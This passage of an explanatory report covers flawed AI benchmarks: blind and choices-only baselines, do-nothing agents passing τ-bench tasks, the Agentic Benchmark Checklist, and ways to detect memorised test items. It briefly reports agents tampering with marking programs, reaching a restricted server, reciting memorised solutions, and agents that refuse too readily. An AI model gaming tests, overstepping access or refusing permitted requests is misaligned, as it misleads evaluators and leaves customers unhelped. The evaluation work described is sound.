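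On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms, training raised the blind score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On CV-Bench, another test of visual perception, the score rose from 47.3 to 60.3. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that included them. Both benchmarks generate questions from templates, which makes such patterns likely. Prompting the model without training it would not have revealed the problem in VSI-Bench. The untrained model scored 25.5 on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, close to the 24.2 it scored on MMStar, whose creators selected questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench multiple-choice questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

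Learning these patterns can be mistaken for progress in spatial reasoning. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them, so little of the improvement clearly depended on the videos.

On MMMU, the training barely changed the probability Qwen2-7B assigned to the correct options, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from earlier training. A small gain from training therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. A stronger model might also learn more from the same text, and a test that removes the images can't detect misleading patterns in them.

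*Humanity's Sixth Sense* shows no sign of containing a group of tasks that GPT-6 Astra could reliably solve without the images and videos. In the control, which removed them, the model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three. If all 67 had been two-choice questions answered by coin flip, it would have passed about ten of them on all three attempts.

### Inference or shortcut

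A model that sees only the answer choices can sometimes work out what the question is. Chandak and colleagues treat any choices-only accuracy above chance as a reason for doubt, because the model doesn't know what question it is answering. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling and that the can is the item one can recycle. The second route takes some of the knowledge that the question was testing, plus an inference that the ordinary test doesn't require.

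Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Letting the models reason before answering improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. They then classified 180 written chains of reasoning on ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it didn't. The main weakness of this evidence is that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. The reasoning passed three standard checks, including one that planted a cue and tested whether the reasoning mentioned it, but Balepur and colleagues treat it only as "soft evidence".

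They also show how an evaluator can use a model's reasoning to repair an item. One question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the experimenters replaced the engine with a kitchen item that would also be correct, such as a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly without the question.

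The BenchMarker toolkit flags an item as having a shortcut only if at least two of three strong models choose the right option without seeing the question, and the question they infer from the options doesn't match the original. On the four-option TruthfulQA, the models chose the right option without the question on 83% of items, but only 6% met both conditions. Removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues conclude that choices-only accuracy alone overstates the problem.

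The 6% may be too low, though, because a model can also recover a question it has seen before. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of 12 models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions in a medical test from their four options, and models that reconstructed more also scored higher on the ordinary test. Either medical knowledge or earlier exposure to the test, or both, could explain this. The rule also relies on a language model to judge whether two questions match, and the best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of shortcut decisions.

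How much it matters that a model can infer the missing question depends on what the score is supposed to show. A model that infers a science question and answers it correctly has still shown some knowledge of science. But if the score is supposed to show that a model can read an X-ray or follow a long passage, a correct answer without the X-ray or the passage counts against the test, however clever the reasoning.

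### Whether the model uses the clue

A classifier can show that a clue exists, but a model that also sees the question may not use it, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set, a group of similar questions designed so that a model taking the shortcut of judging by the options alone would get some wrong. They drew 820 questions from six commonsense datasets with high choices-only accuracy and gave 12 models both the question and the options. They found no reliance on the shortcut and concluded that high leaderboard ranks don't come solely from exploiting it. The shortcut could still account for part of a score, and the result covers only commonsense questions and models available in 2024.

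Another approach is to measure how far the question changes the model's preferences. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, give each option *x* the score

[log *P*(*x* | *Q*, *C*) − log *P*(*x* | *C*)] / [−log *P*(*x* | *C*)].

Here *P*(*x* | *C*) is the probability the model assigns to option *x* given only the choices *C*, and *P*(*x* | *Q*, *C*) is the probability it assigns given the question *Q* as well. An option scores 0 if the question leaves its probability unchanged and 1 if the question raises its probability to 1. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

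Cho and colleagues tested the method by replacing one wrong option with something irrelevant. When HellaSwag endings were scored the usual way, by raw probability, 93% of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions moved to the ending "Hello, everyone." With the new score, fewer than 0.2% did. The new score gave less protection when the model saw all the options and answered with a letter. On MMLU, the model chose an option telling it to ignore the others 27% of the time under the usual scoring and 10% under the new one.

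The method can also reject a sensible answer. Suppose the question raises one option's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and another's from 0.1 to 0.3. The first is still twice as likely according to the model, but it scores 0.26 and the second scores 0.48, so the second counts as the model's answer. Because the score measures the question's influence, the right option has less room to score well if the model already favoured it without the question. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

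Cho and colleagues also estimate how often the options influence the model's answer more than the question does. They take the model's two highest-ranked options and test whether the gap between them comes more from the options alone or from adding the question. In the lettered format, the options contributed more in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B answered 67.8% of MMLU questions correctly. Correct answers in which the question contributed more made up 53.8% of all answers, and those in which the options contributed more made up 14.1%. The model may have understood the questions in the second group too, so the 14.1% isn't a count of lucky answers.

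### Where the success comes from

Cao and colleagues tried to find the cause by changing the options and repeating the choices-only test. Shuffling the options barely changed average accuracy on ARC, which went from 38.37% to 38.19%, so position preference was not the explanation. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%, still above the 25% chance level. The correct answers alone therefore gave some help, but much of the success depended on the original set of four options.

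Cao and colleagues suspected that models had memorised those sets. Choices-only accuracy rose as they trained models on more test items, with correlations above 0.9. They then trained Llama-2 7B on 15 MMLU subjects and kept 15 others as a control. Its choices-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it had trained on and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. They concluded that contamination is the main cause of the bias.

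The experiment shows that contamination *can* produce choices-only success, but not that it did so in the models as released. Swapping the wrong options also breaks up odd-one-out patterns and makes the question harder to infer, so either effect could also explain the drop on MMLU. Accuracy on the control subjects rose by nearly nine points although the model had never trained on them. Their score of 36.5% is close to the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached on MMLU, which suggests that some clues carry over from one item to another. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested for memorisation more directly in 2024, by showing the question with four identical or blank options and asking for the letter of the correct one. Their models beat the majority baseline only once, and narrowly. That test would miss a model that had memorised the answer's wording but not its letter.

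### Replacing the chance level

An evaluator can replace 1/*k* in the chance correction with the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a model scores 85% on a test with ten options. With uniform chance, its corrected score is (0.85 − 0.10)/0.90, or 83%. With the classifier's 41% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, it is (0.85 − 0.41)/0.59, or 75%. The gap between the two corrected scores is much larger for a weaker model.

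| Chance level | Model with 85% raw | Model with 50% raw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform guessing) | 83% | 44% |
| 23% (options alone, prompted) | 81% | 35% |
| 41% (options alone, trained) | 75% | 15% |

The lower figures are a sensitivity check and should not replace the first row as estimates of ability. Treating 75% as the share of questions the model can really answer would assume, without evidence, that it follows the classifier's clues whenever it doesn't know the answer. The true floor could also be higher than 41%, because a better classifier might find more clues in the options. The table does show that the stronger model's score is well above anything the options alone are known to provide, while the weaker model's 50% is only nine points above what a small classifier achieves without reading the questions.

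## Running an agent that does nothing

An AI agent works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or changing a booking. Many agent tests mark only the final state, by comparing the database or files the agent leaves behind with the correct ones. These tasks have no answer options, so the choices-only test doesn't apply, but an easy no-information baseline is a *do-nothing agent*, which takes no action or returns an empty response. If it passes a task, the marking program has given credit for a state that existed before the agent started.

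This can happen because some tasks are impossible by design. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule that applies and declines, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that never reads the customer's message also leaves the database unchanged.

### The τ-bench airline tasks

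τ-bench, a widely used test from the company Sierra, contains many such tasks. The agent gets a policy document, tools for reading and changing a database, and a customer played by a language model. The marking program checks the final database and, on some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains certain text.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 out of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent gets the same result on every run, so it scores 38% whether passing a task requires one success in several attempts or success in all of them.

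A second control replied with everything in the database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because some tasks require only that the reply contain a short piece of text, such as "4".

The marking program catches wrong actions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed recorded τ-bench runs through it without calling a model. Corrupting one database change in a successful run lowered its score from 1 to 0. But an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, slightly fewer than the 7 implied by Zhu and colleagues' figure.

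Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists 26 results between 10% and 56%, and half of them are below the do-nothing agent's 38%. Some of these low scores come from a fault in the test software. According to *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), τ-bench computes a score only when a conversation formally ends, and Princeton's general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that didn't count. Only about half of its runs were scored, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. A do-nothing agent run through the same software might also have scored below 38%, so evaluators should run controls through the same software as the agents they are testing.

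### Splitting the score

An evaluator could use 38% as the chance level in the correction formula, which would lower the best leaderboard score from 56% to 29% and the GPT-4o agent's score from 35% to −5%. These figures still don't show which tasks an agent can do. Reporting two scores would be more informative, one for the 19 tasks that an empty response passes and one for the other 31, which require a change to the database or particular text in the reply. In the table below, the second and third agents are hypothetical.

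| Agent | 19 tasks that need no change | Other 31 tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 38% |
| Refuses too readily | 18 (95%) | 10 (32%) | 56% |
| Complies too readily | 8 (42%) | 20 (65%) | 56% |

The last two agents have the same overall score, but one turns away customers the airline should help, and the other grants requests that the policy forbids. Averaging the two percentages would not solve the problem, because it would raise the do-nothing agent's score from 38% to 50%.

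### What the repairs changed

Zhu and colleagues' group released a patch for τ-bench. According to the notes in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a do-nothing agent will no longer score as high as 38%, but the notes don't give its new score. Sierra's successor to τ-bench, τ²-bench, also fixes several known problems. But *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, and the marking doesn't check which calls the agent made. A do-nothing agent could still pass any of these tasks that doesn't also require the agent to output particular text.

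Princeton's cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the 50 original tasks. It leaves out tasks with wrong answer keys, answer keys that break the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, or past dates that make the request impossible. These faults mostly lower the scores of capable agents. In a closely related analysis, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents.

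Removing faulty tasks does not necessarily remove the tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing. Passing that way isn't among the listed reasons for exclusion, and an empty response can satisfy a correct answer key. A do-nothing agent could score anywhere from 0% to 73% on the cleaned version, depending on how many of the 19 tasks remain among the 26. Anyone who uses the cleaned version needs to run the do-nothing control again, including for measures of repeatability.

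In December 2025, Princeton also removed all leaderboard results for one *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control code around a model. This scaffold came with the official τ-bench code and showed the model worked examples before each task, but some of those examples were test items. According to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) paper, the team found the leak through an automated search of the agents' logs after finishing the runs. A do-nothing agent could not have exposed this leak because it does not use the examples.

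### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent test. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. For example, a flight task lacks task validity if an agent can pass it without knowing the ticketing rules. *Outcome validity* means that the marking program reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task, which is not the case when a coding task's tests accept a faulty program.

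They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items covering the two kinds of validity and the reporting of results. Several items deal with guessing:

- An agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer.
- The correct answer should be too complex to guess.
- Random or trivial changes should be unlikely to produce the correct final state.
- The benchmark's report should include the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

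Nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed failed the last item. The exception was GAIA, a test of general assistants, which reported results for a search engine.

The two conditions can be hard to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues describe the τ-bench problem as a failure of task validity, but in their assessment they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct the points under outcome validity. Both readings make sense, since one could say that the task is too easy to pass or that the marking program should have looked for a refusal. The evaluator has to fix the item in either case.

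The checklist also exposed inflated scores on WebArena, which tests agents on websites. A do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of tasks because some have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that marks them accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that marking problems inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

The inflation was much larger on KernelBench, where models write programs for graphics chips. KernelBench runs each program on random numbers and compares its output with that of a correct program, but it never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues added tests that vary these, written by a language model and checked by hand. They found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Some KernelBench tasks also have outputs that barely depend on the input. One task is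 to compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns *n* numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The mean is always 1/*n*, so a program that ignored its input and returned that constant would always be correct.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web software. For one type of attack, the marking program looked for a certain command in the database log without checking that the database had run it, which inflated scores by 32.5%. For another type, trial runs passed so consistently that the team suspected a bug, and they found that agents could reach a supposedly restricted server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

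Agents can sometimes score highly by tampering with the marking program. Preventing this is a security problem, and the simple controls below don't test for it.

### Which controls to run

Running a do-nothing agent reveals only some of the tasks that an agent can pass without solving them, so an evaluator should run several simple controls. These take little compute because none needs a capable model.

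| Control | What it does | What a pass may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | Ends the task at once | The starting state counts as success, or the marker accepts a blank reply |
| Blanket refusal | Always says that the rules forbid the request | The marker accepts a refusal without a correct reason |
| Random valid action | Makes a permitted change chosen at random | The correct state is easy to reach by luck |
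| Copied input | Returns the original file, text or code unchanged | The tests don't check the requested change |
| Answer dump | Returns all the data it can find | The marker only searches for a piece of text |

The agent that refuses every request is most useful for checking a benchmark after a repair. If a τ-bench patch required only that the agent say no, the do-nothing agent would fail but the refusing agent would still pass. The random agent needs many runs, since a single run could fail to reveal a task that the agent passes one time in five. On tasks that need no change to the database, it should do worse than the empty response, because any change it makes is an error.

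The evaluator should read every item a control passes and remove any whose task was already complete at the start or is impossible because of a mistake. If the marking is too lenient, the evaluator can tighten it and run all the controls again. If the correct response is to change nothing, the item can stay, but its score should go in a separate column. The highest score any single control still gets becomes the chance level for the whole test.

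A do-nothing agent that fails every task is harder to interpret, because it would fail a broken task too. The evaluator therefore also needs to run the reference solution and confirm that it passes. *Veritas* did this on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. In the *Veritas* setup, the reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, and another 11 tasks gave no verdict or could not be set up. The do-nothing agent failed all the remaining tasks, as it should. This result shows only that the tests reject an untouched starting state. They could still accept a half-finished solution.

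### Keeping the impossible tasks

Some benchmark builders avoid the problem by leaving out impossible tasks. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) discards or regenerates any task that an agent cannot carry out. It compares the state of the software before and after each run, requires the expected changes, and treats specified side effects as failures. A do-nothing agent can therefore pass few tasks, but the test can't show whether an agent declines when it should.

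Declining correctly is a real ability, and agents differ in it. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-bench tasks in which the customer presses for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on all five attempts at similar rates, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy as Gemini.

FixedBench consists of 200 tasks in which a coding agent receives a report of a bug that someone has already fixed, so the right response is to change nothing. *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that every major coding agent failed more than a third of the time. An agent that does nothing would score 100%. The failures are still informative, because needless changes are real mistakes. A high score would mean much less unless the same agent also fixed bugs that were still there.

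Impossible tasks should therefore stay in the test, but passing them should require more than leaving the database unchanged. The marking program could require the agent to give a reason specific to the case. For the non-refundable ticket, the agent might have to state the fare type and the booking date. "Our policy doesn't allow this" would not be enough, and neither would the fare type alone if there were only two or three to guess from.

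The marking program could instead check the log for evidence that the agent read the booking before it refused. It should not require an exact sequence of steps, since Pysklo and colleagues point out that such marking penalises agents that reach the right result by another route. An agent that looked up every booking and then refused every request would still pass this check. To catch it, the evaluator can pair each impossible task with a nearly identical one in which the ticket is refundable, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so that an agent that always refuses or never acts scores zero.

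## Finding answers the model has already seen and estimating their effect

The controls described so far can't detect memorised answers, because constant programs and do-nothing agents haven't been trained on the test. An evaluator who suspects contamination has to determine whether the model saw an item and its answer before the test, and how much that raised the score. Exposure may not have raised it at all, because the model may not have improved on the item after seeing it in training, or may have been able to solve it anyway. Most detection methods address only whether exposure happened.

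### Searching for signs of exposure

The most direct method is to search the training data for test text. Outsiders can rarely do this because most developers don't publish their data. Developers usually remove training documents that share a long enough run of words or characters with a test item. To find what such filters miss, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the data of Olmo 3, an open model, for training items that pose the same task as a test item. It found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

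The reported share of test items with a duplicate may be too high. A language model judged up to 100 candidates per item from each dataset, and in a hand-checked sample it accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, an item with no duplicates would almost certainly get at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the matches, which should have removed many errors. Some real duplicates are also harmless. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and anyone who has learned to program has probably written one.

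When a model's training data isn't public, an evaluator can search the web for the test questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searched for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% because the results contained both much of the question's text and the correct answer. Finding a question and its answer online doesn't prove that a model trained on them. The paper also estimates that exposure raised accuracy by 4 points, but it didn't measure this gain. It multiplied the accuracy, the share of flagged questions and an assumed factor of 0.4.

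Other methods use the model's *loss* on a text, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Loss tends to be lower on text from the training data, but it is also low on text that is easy to predict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that detectors based on loss and similar signals lose much of their power on reasoning models after further training, while the scores remain inflated.

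An evaluator can also hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to restore it. Success is fairly strong evidence of exposure, since the question seldom determines the exact wording of a wrong option. In the MMLU study, six models restored an average of 14.2% of the hidden options word for word. The same study reports signs of memorisation on 72.5% of questions, but that figure includes partial matches and questions where the model filled in a single missing word, which a fluent reader can often do from context.

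### Letting the model keep writing

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a method that gives much stronger evidence. It tests base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model is usually prompted with a few solved examples and then the test question. The experimenters let the model keep writing past its answer, up to a fixed length, and check whether it writes out other items from the same test.

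Given a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four in the test's order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling of "example" from the original.

An item counts as exposed only if the model reproduces the complete question, all its options or context, and the correct answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but paraphrases, equivalent answers and anything already in the prompt don't count. In a test of four base models on 20 benchmarks, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

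A long exact match is hard to explain unless the model has seen the item, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can benefit from an item it doesn't recite. The strict rule counts an item as exposed only if the model reproduces both the question and the reference solution, so it also misses some items whose questions the model recites. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced the questions for 98.8% of HumanEval+, but only 6.1% of the items count as exposed under this rule.

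False matches can also occur. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can produce the other even if it wasn't in its training data. All four models produced matches for between 12.6% and 14.4% of this test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns against treating these matches as leakage.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

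The same paper proposes an *Anti-Hack score*, which counts every exposed item as wrong but keeps it in the total. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 1.3. The averages include the WinoGrande matches despite the warning about them, and those matches account for over a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

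The Anti-Hack score gives no credit for exposed items, so it is a penalty and not an estimate of what the model could do without exposure. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.21 to 17.21. Exposed items make up 80.1% of the test, and ERNIE loses 74.00 points on them, so it had answered 92% of them correctly (74.00/80.1). It answered 86% of the items not known to be exposed correctly (17.21/19.9). With the same items exposed, a model that answered every question correctly would get an Anti-Hack score of 19.9.

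The same calculation gives very different results on other tests.

| Benchmark | Items exposed | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Right on exposed items | Right on other items | Original scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% | 72–85 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% | 88–96 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76% | 50% | 48–51 |

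On the GPQA-Main science questions, ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the exposed items than on the other items. It got 50% of the other items right, which is close to what other models scored on the whole test. If it would also have got 50% of the exposed items right without having seen them, exposure raised its overall score by about 9 points, but the Anti-Hack score deducts 26. On OpenBookQA, the Anti-Hack score deducts 84 points, although the model did almost as well on the items it didn't recite as on those it did.

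These splits aren't random, so the exposed items may be easier or harder than the rest. The "other" items may include some that the model has memorised but didn't recite, which would make its 86% on GSM8K too high. A split may also leave too few items to measure anything, as on HumanEval, where only six remain and ERNIE solved all of them.

Training on some benchmark items can also improve performance on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so an evaluator comparing them would have found no effect of exposure. On logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the half used in training and 6.5 on the other, so the evaluator would have found only 5 points of the 11.5-point gain.

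Even light exposure can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 training items in Olmo's data. Training at that rate on reworded MuSR items raised accuracy on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in three model families. Some of this may be real learning, because practice on story puzzles could teach a model to solve them. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, which suggests a narrower skill, but those tests were poor controls. Olmo scored close to chance on the test paired with MuSR, and the test paired with the logic puzzles covers school science.

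An evaluator can learn more by scoring items known to be exposed separately from the rest than by applying the penalty. A useful report gives the number of items and the accuracy for each group.

### Experiments that control exposure

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure more reliably by deliberately adding test questions to a model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made almost no difference to the score. At about 100 copies, the score jumped to the highest level the models reached.

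The loss changed much sooner. With a single copy of the test in the training data, nearly all the models had a lower test loss than the fitted trend predicted for unlimited training on clean data. A detector based on loss could therefore have correctly identified exposure in models whose scores had hardly benefited from it.

On other kinds of test, far fewer copies can have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed the Hubble experiment, which compared a model trained on planted test questions with a matching model trained without them. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40. Hubble used question-answering tests, whereas a model taking MATH has to write out a whole solution without straying from the one it memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues found that memorised solutions were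 harder to reproduce when they were longer or when the model chose its words more randomly. The two experiments also used different models, so test format may not be the only reason for the difference.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the gain from contamination disappeared. They conclude that the models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it. The result may not apply to capable models, because the largest model they tested had 344 million parameters, and the uncontaminated models solved almost none of the problems. A model that can already do some algebra might adapt a memorised solution to a reworded problem.

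Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found gains that did persist after rewording. Singh used 2,048 new tasks in database queries and Python, each with four possible values to fill in. The correct value depended on a private record attached to the task's unique key, so a model could not work it out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the records for a different half of the tasks. Every task was therefore new to one version and familiar to the other, so the gains could not come from the exposed tasks being easier.

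Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and task type. The unexposed versions scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. The largest gain took accuracy to 35.7%, or 14% after correcting for chance. The models had therefore recalled the answer to only about one task in seven, although each training record appeared 32 times.

Gains were almost unchanged on paraphrased tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and were 2.8 to 5.6 points on versions with renamed tables or fields. Every version of a task kept the same unique key, which weakens this result. A real exam question has no such key, and rewording it can remove the phrases that the model memorized. Singh also points out that the experiment measures the effect of deliberate extra training, not of ordinary web data. The gains of 3 to 11 points therefore don't justify a standard deduction from scores on other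 benchmarks.

### Rewording a public test

Rewording test questions requires no access to training data, which makes it popular with outside evaluators. In the MMLU study, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways, once with different wording and once with indirect references to key people or events. Average accuracy across six models was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

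Memorised wording could explain the fall, but so could the extra step in an indirect question, where the model has to identify the person or event before it can answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases it had written, perhaps because its own phrasing was easier for it to interpret. The results also conflict on the size of the fall from original to indirect wording, which is 7.0 points when averaged over models but 11.5 when averaged over subjects, and the two averages start from different scores for the original questions.

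The paper argues that accuracy fell most in the subjects with the most exposure. The largest falls were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each. But the web search had flagged 12.7% of professional questions, which include law, and 10.3% of humanities questions, which include ethics, compared with 13.8% overall. Accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points, although science and mathematics was the category with the highest exposure.

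A rewording test needs a control, because rewording can make questions harder. The evaluator could reword some new, unpublished questions in the same way and give the model both versions. If accuracy also fell by 5 points on those, a 5-point fall on the public questions would not be evidence that the model had seen them.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model is given the bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that it stopped because many of the hidden tests reject correct fixes and because models have seen some of the problems and solutions.

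The faulty tests helped to expose the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, some of which required details missing from the bug report. One test expected a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included both that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Evaluators can use items like these to detect prior exposure, because the more arbitrary the missing detail, the harder it is to explain a pass without it. However, the model's knowledge may have come from outside the benchmark, since the same change appears in the project's public release notes.

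OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the correct fix, so a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited the problem description and the fix for one task when given only the task's ID number.

This shows that all three models had seen some of the material. OpenAI published examples but not a count of exposed tasks. It also did not estimate how much exposure had raised any score, so its claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no model recited a complete fix.

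*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar behaviour in newer agents. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that appear only in the hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. One such task asks for harmony in the style of Bach. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the tests check, although the task doesn't mention them. Vocal ranges are standard textbook material, so this example is weaker evidence than an arbitrary rule would be.

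### Answers that agents find during the test

An agent with web access can find the answer to a test question while taking the test, even if the answer wasn't in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in the logs of Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-search agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older exam-based test, the agent opened pages that revealed the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another exam-based test.

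Finding the answer online explains only part of the benefit of searching. Web access raised Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent got 97.5% of questions right when it found the answer, and 84.4% when its searches returned sites that host test material but it found neither the question nor the answer. If it would have got 84.4% of the first group right without finding the answers, the leaked answers account for about 3 of the 15 points gained. Wang and colleagues report an effect of up to 4% on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test.

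These comparisons are reliable only if the groups of questions are equally difficult, which they may not be. On MedQA, the agent was less accurate on questions where its searches returned sites that host test material (88.0%) than on the rest (92.8%). Harder questions probably lead to more searching, and more searching turns up more of these sites. A cleaner experiment would be to run the same questions twice, with the pages that contain test material blocked the second time.

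*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that this kind of contamination is a property of a particular run, not of the benchmark. A benchmark's creators can't certify that a later user's agent won't find the answers. The evaluator has to block the known sources, keep a log of searches and pages, and report what the agent found. Cutting off the internet doesn't help when the answer is inside the test environment, for example when a code repository's version history already contains the fix.

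### Questions about events that have already happened

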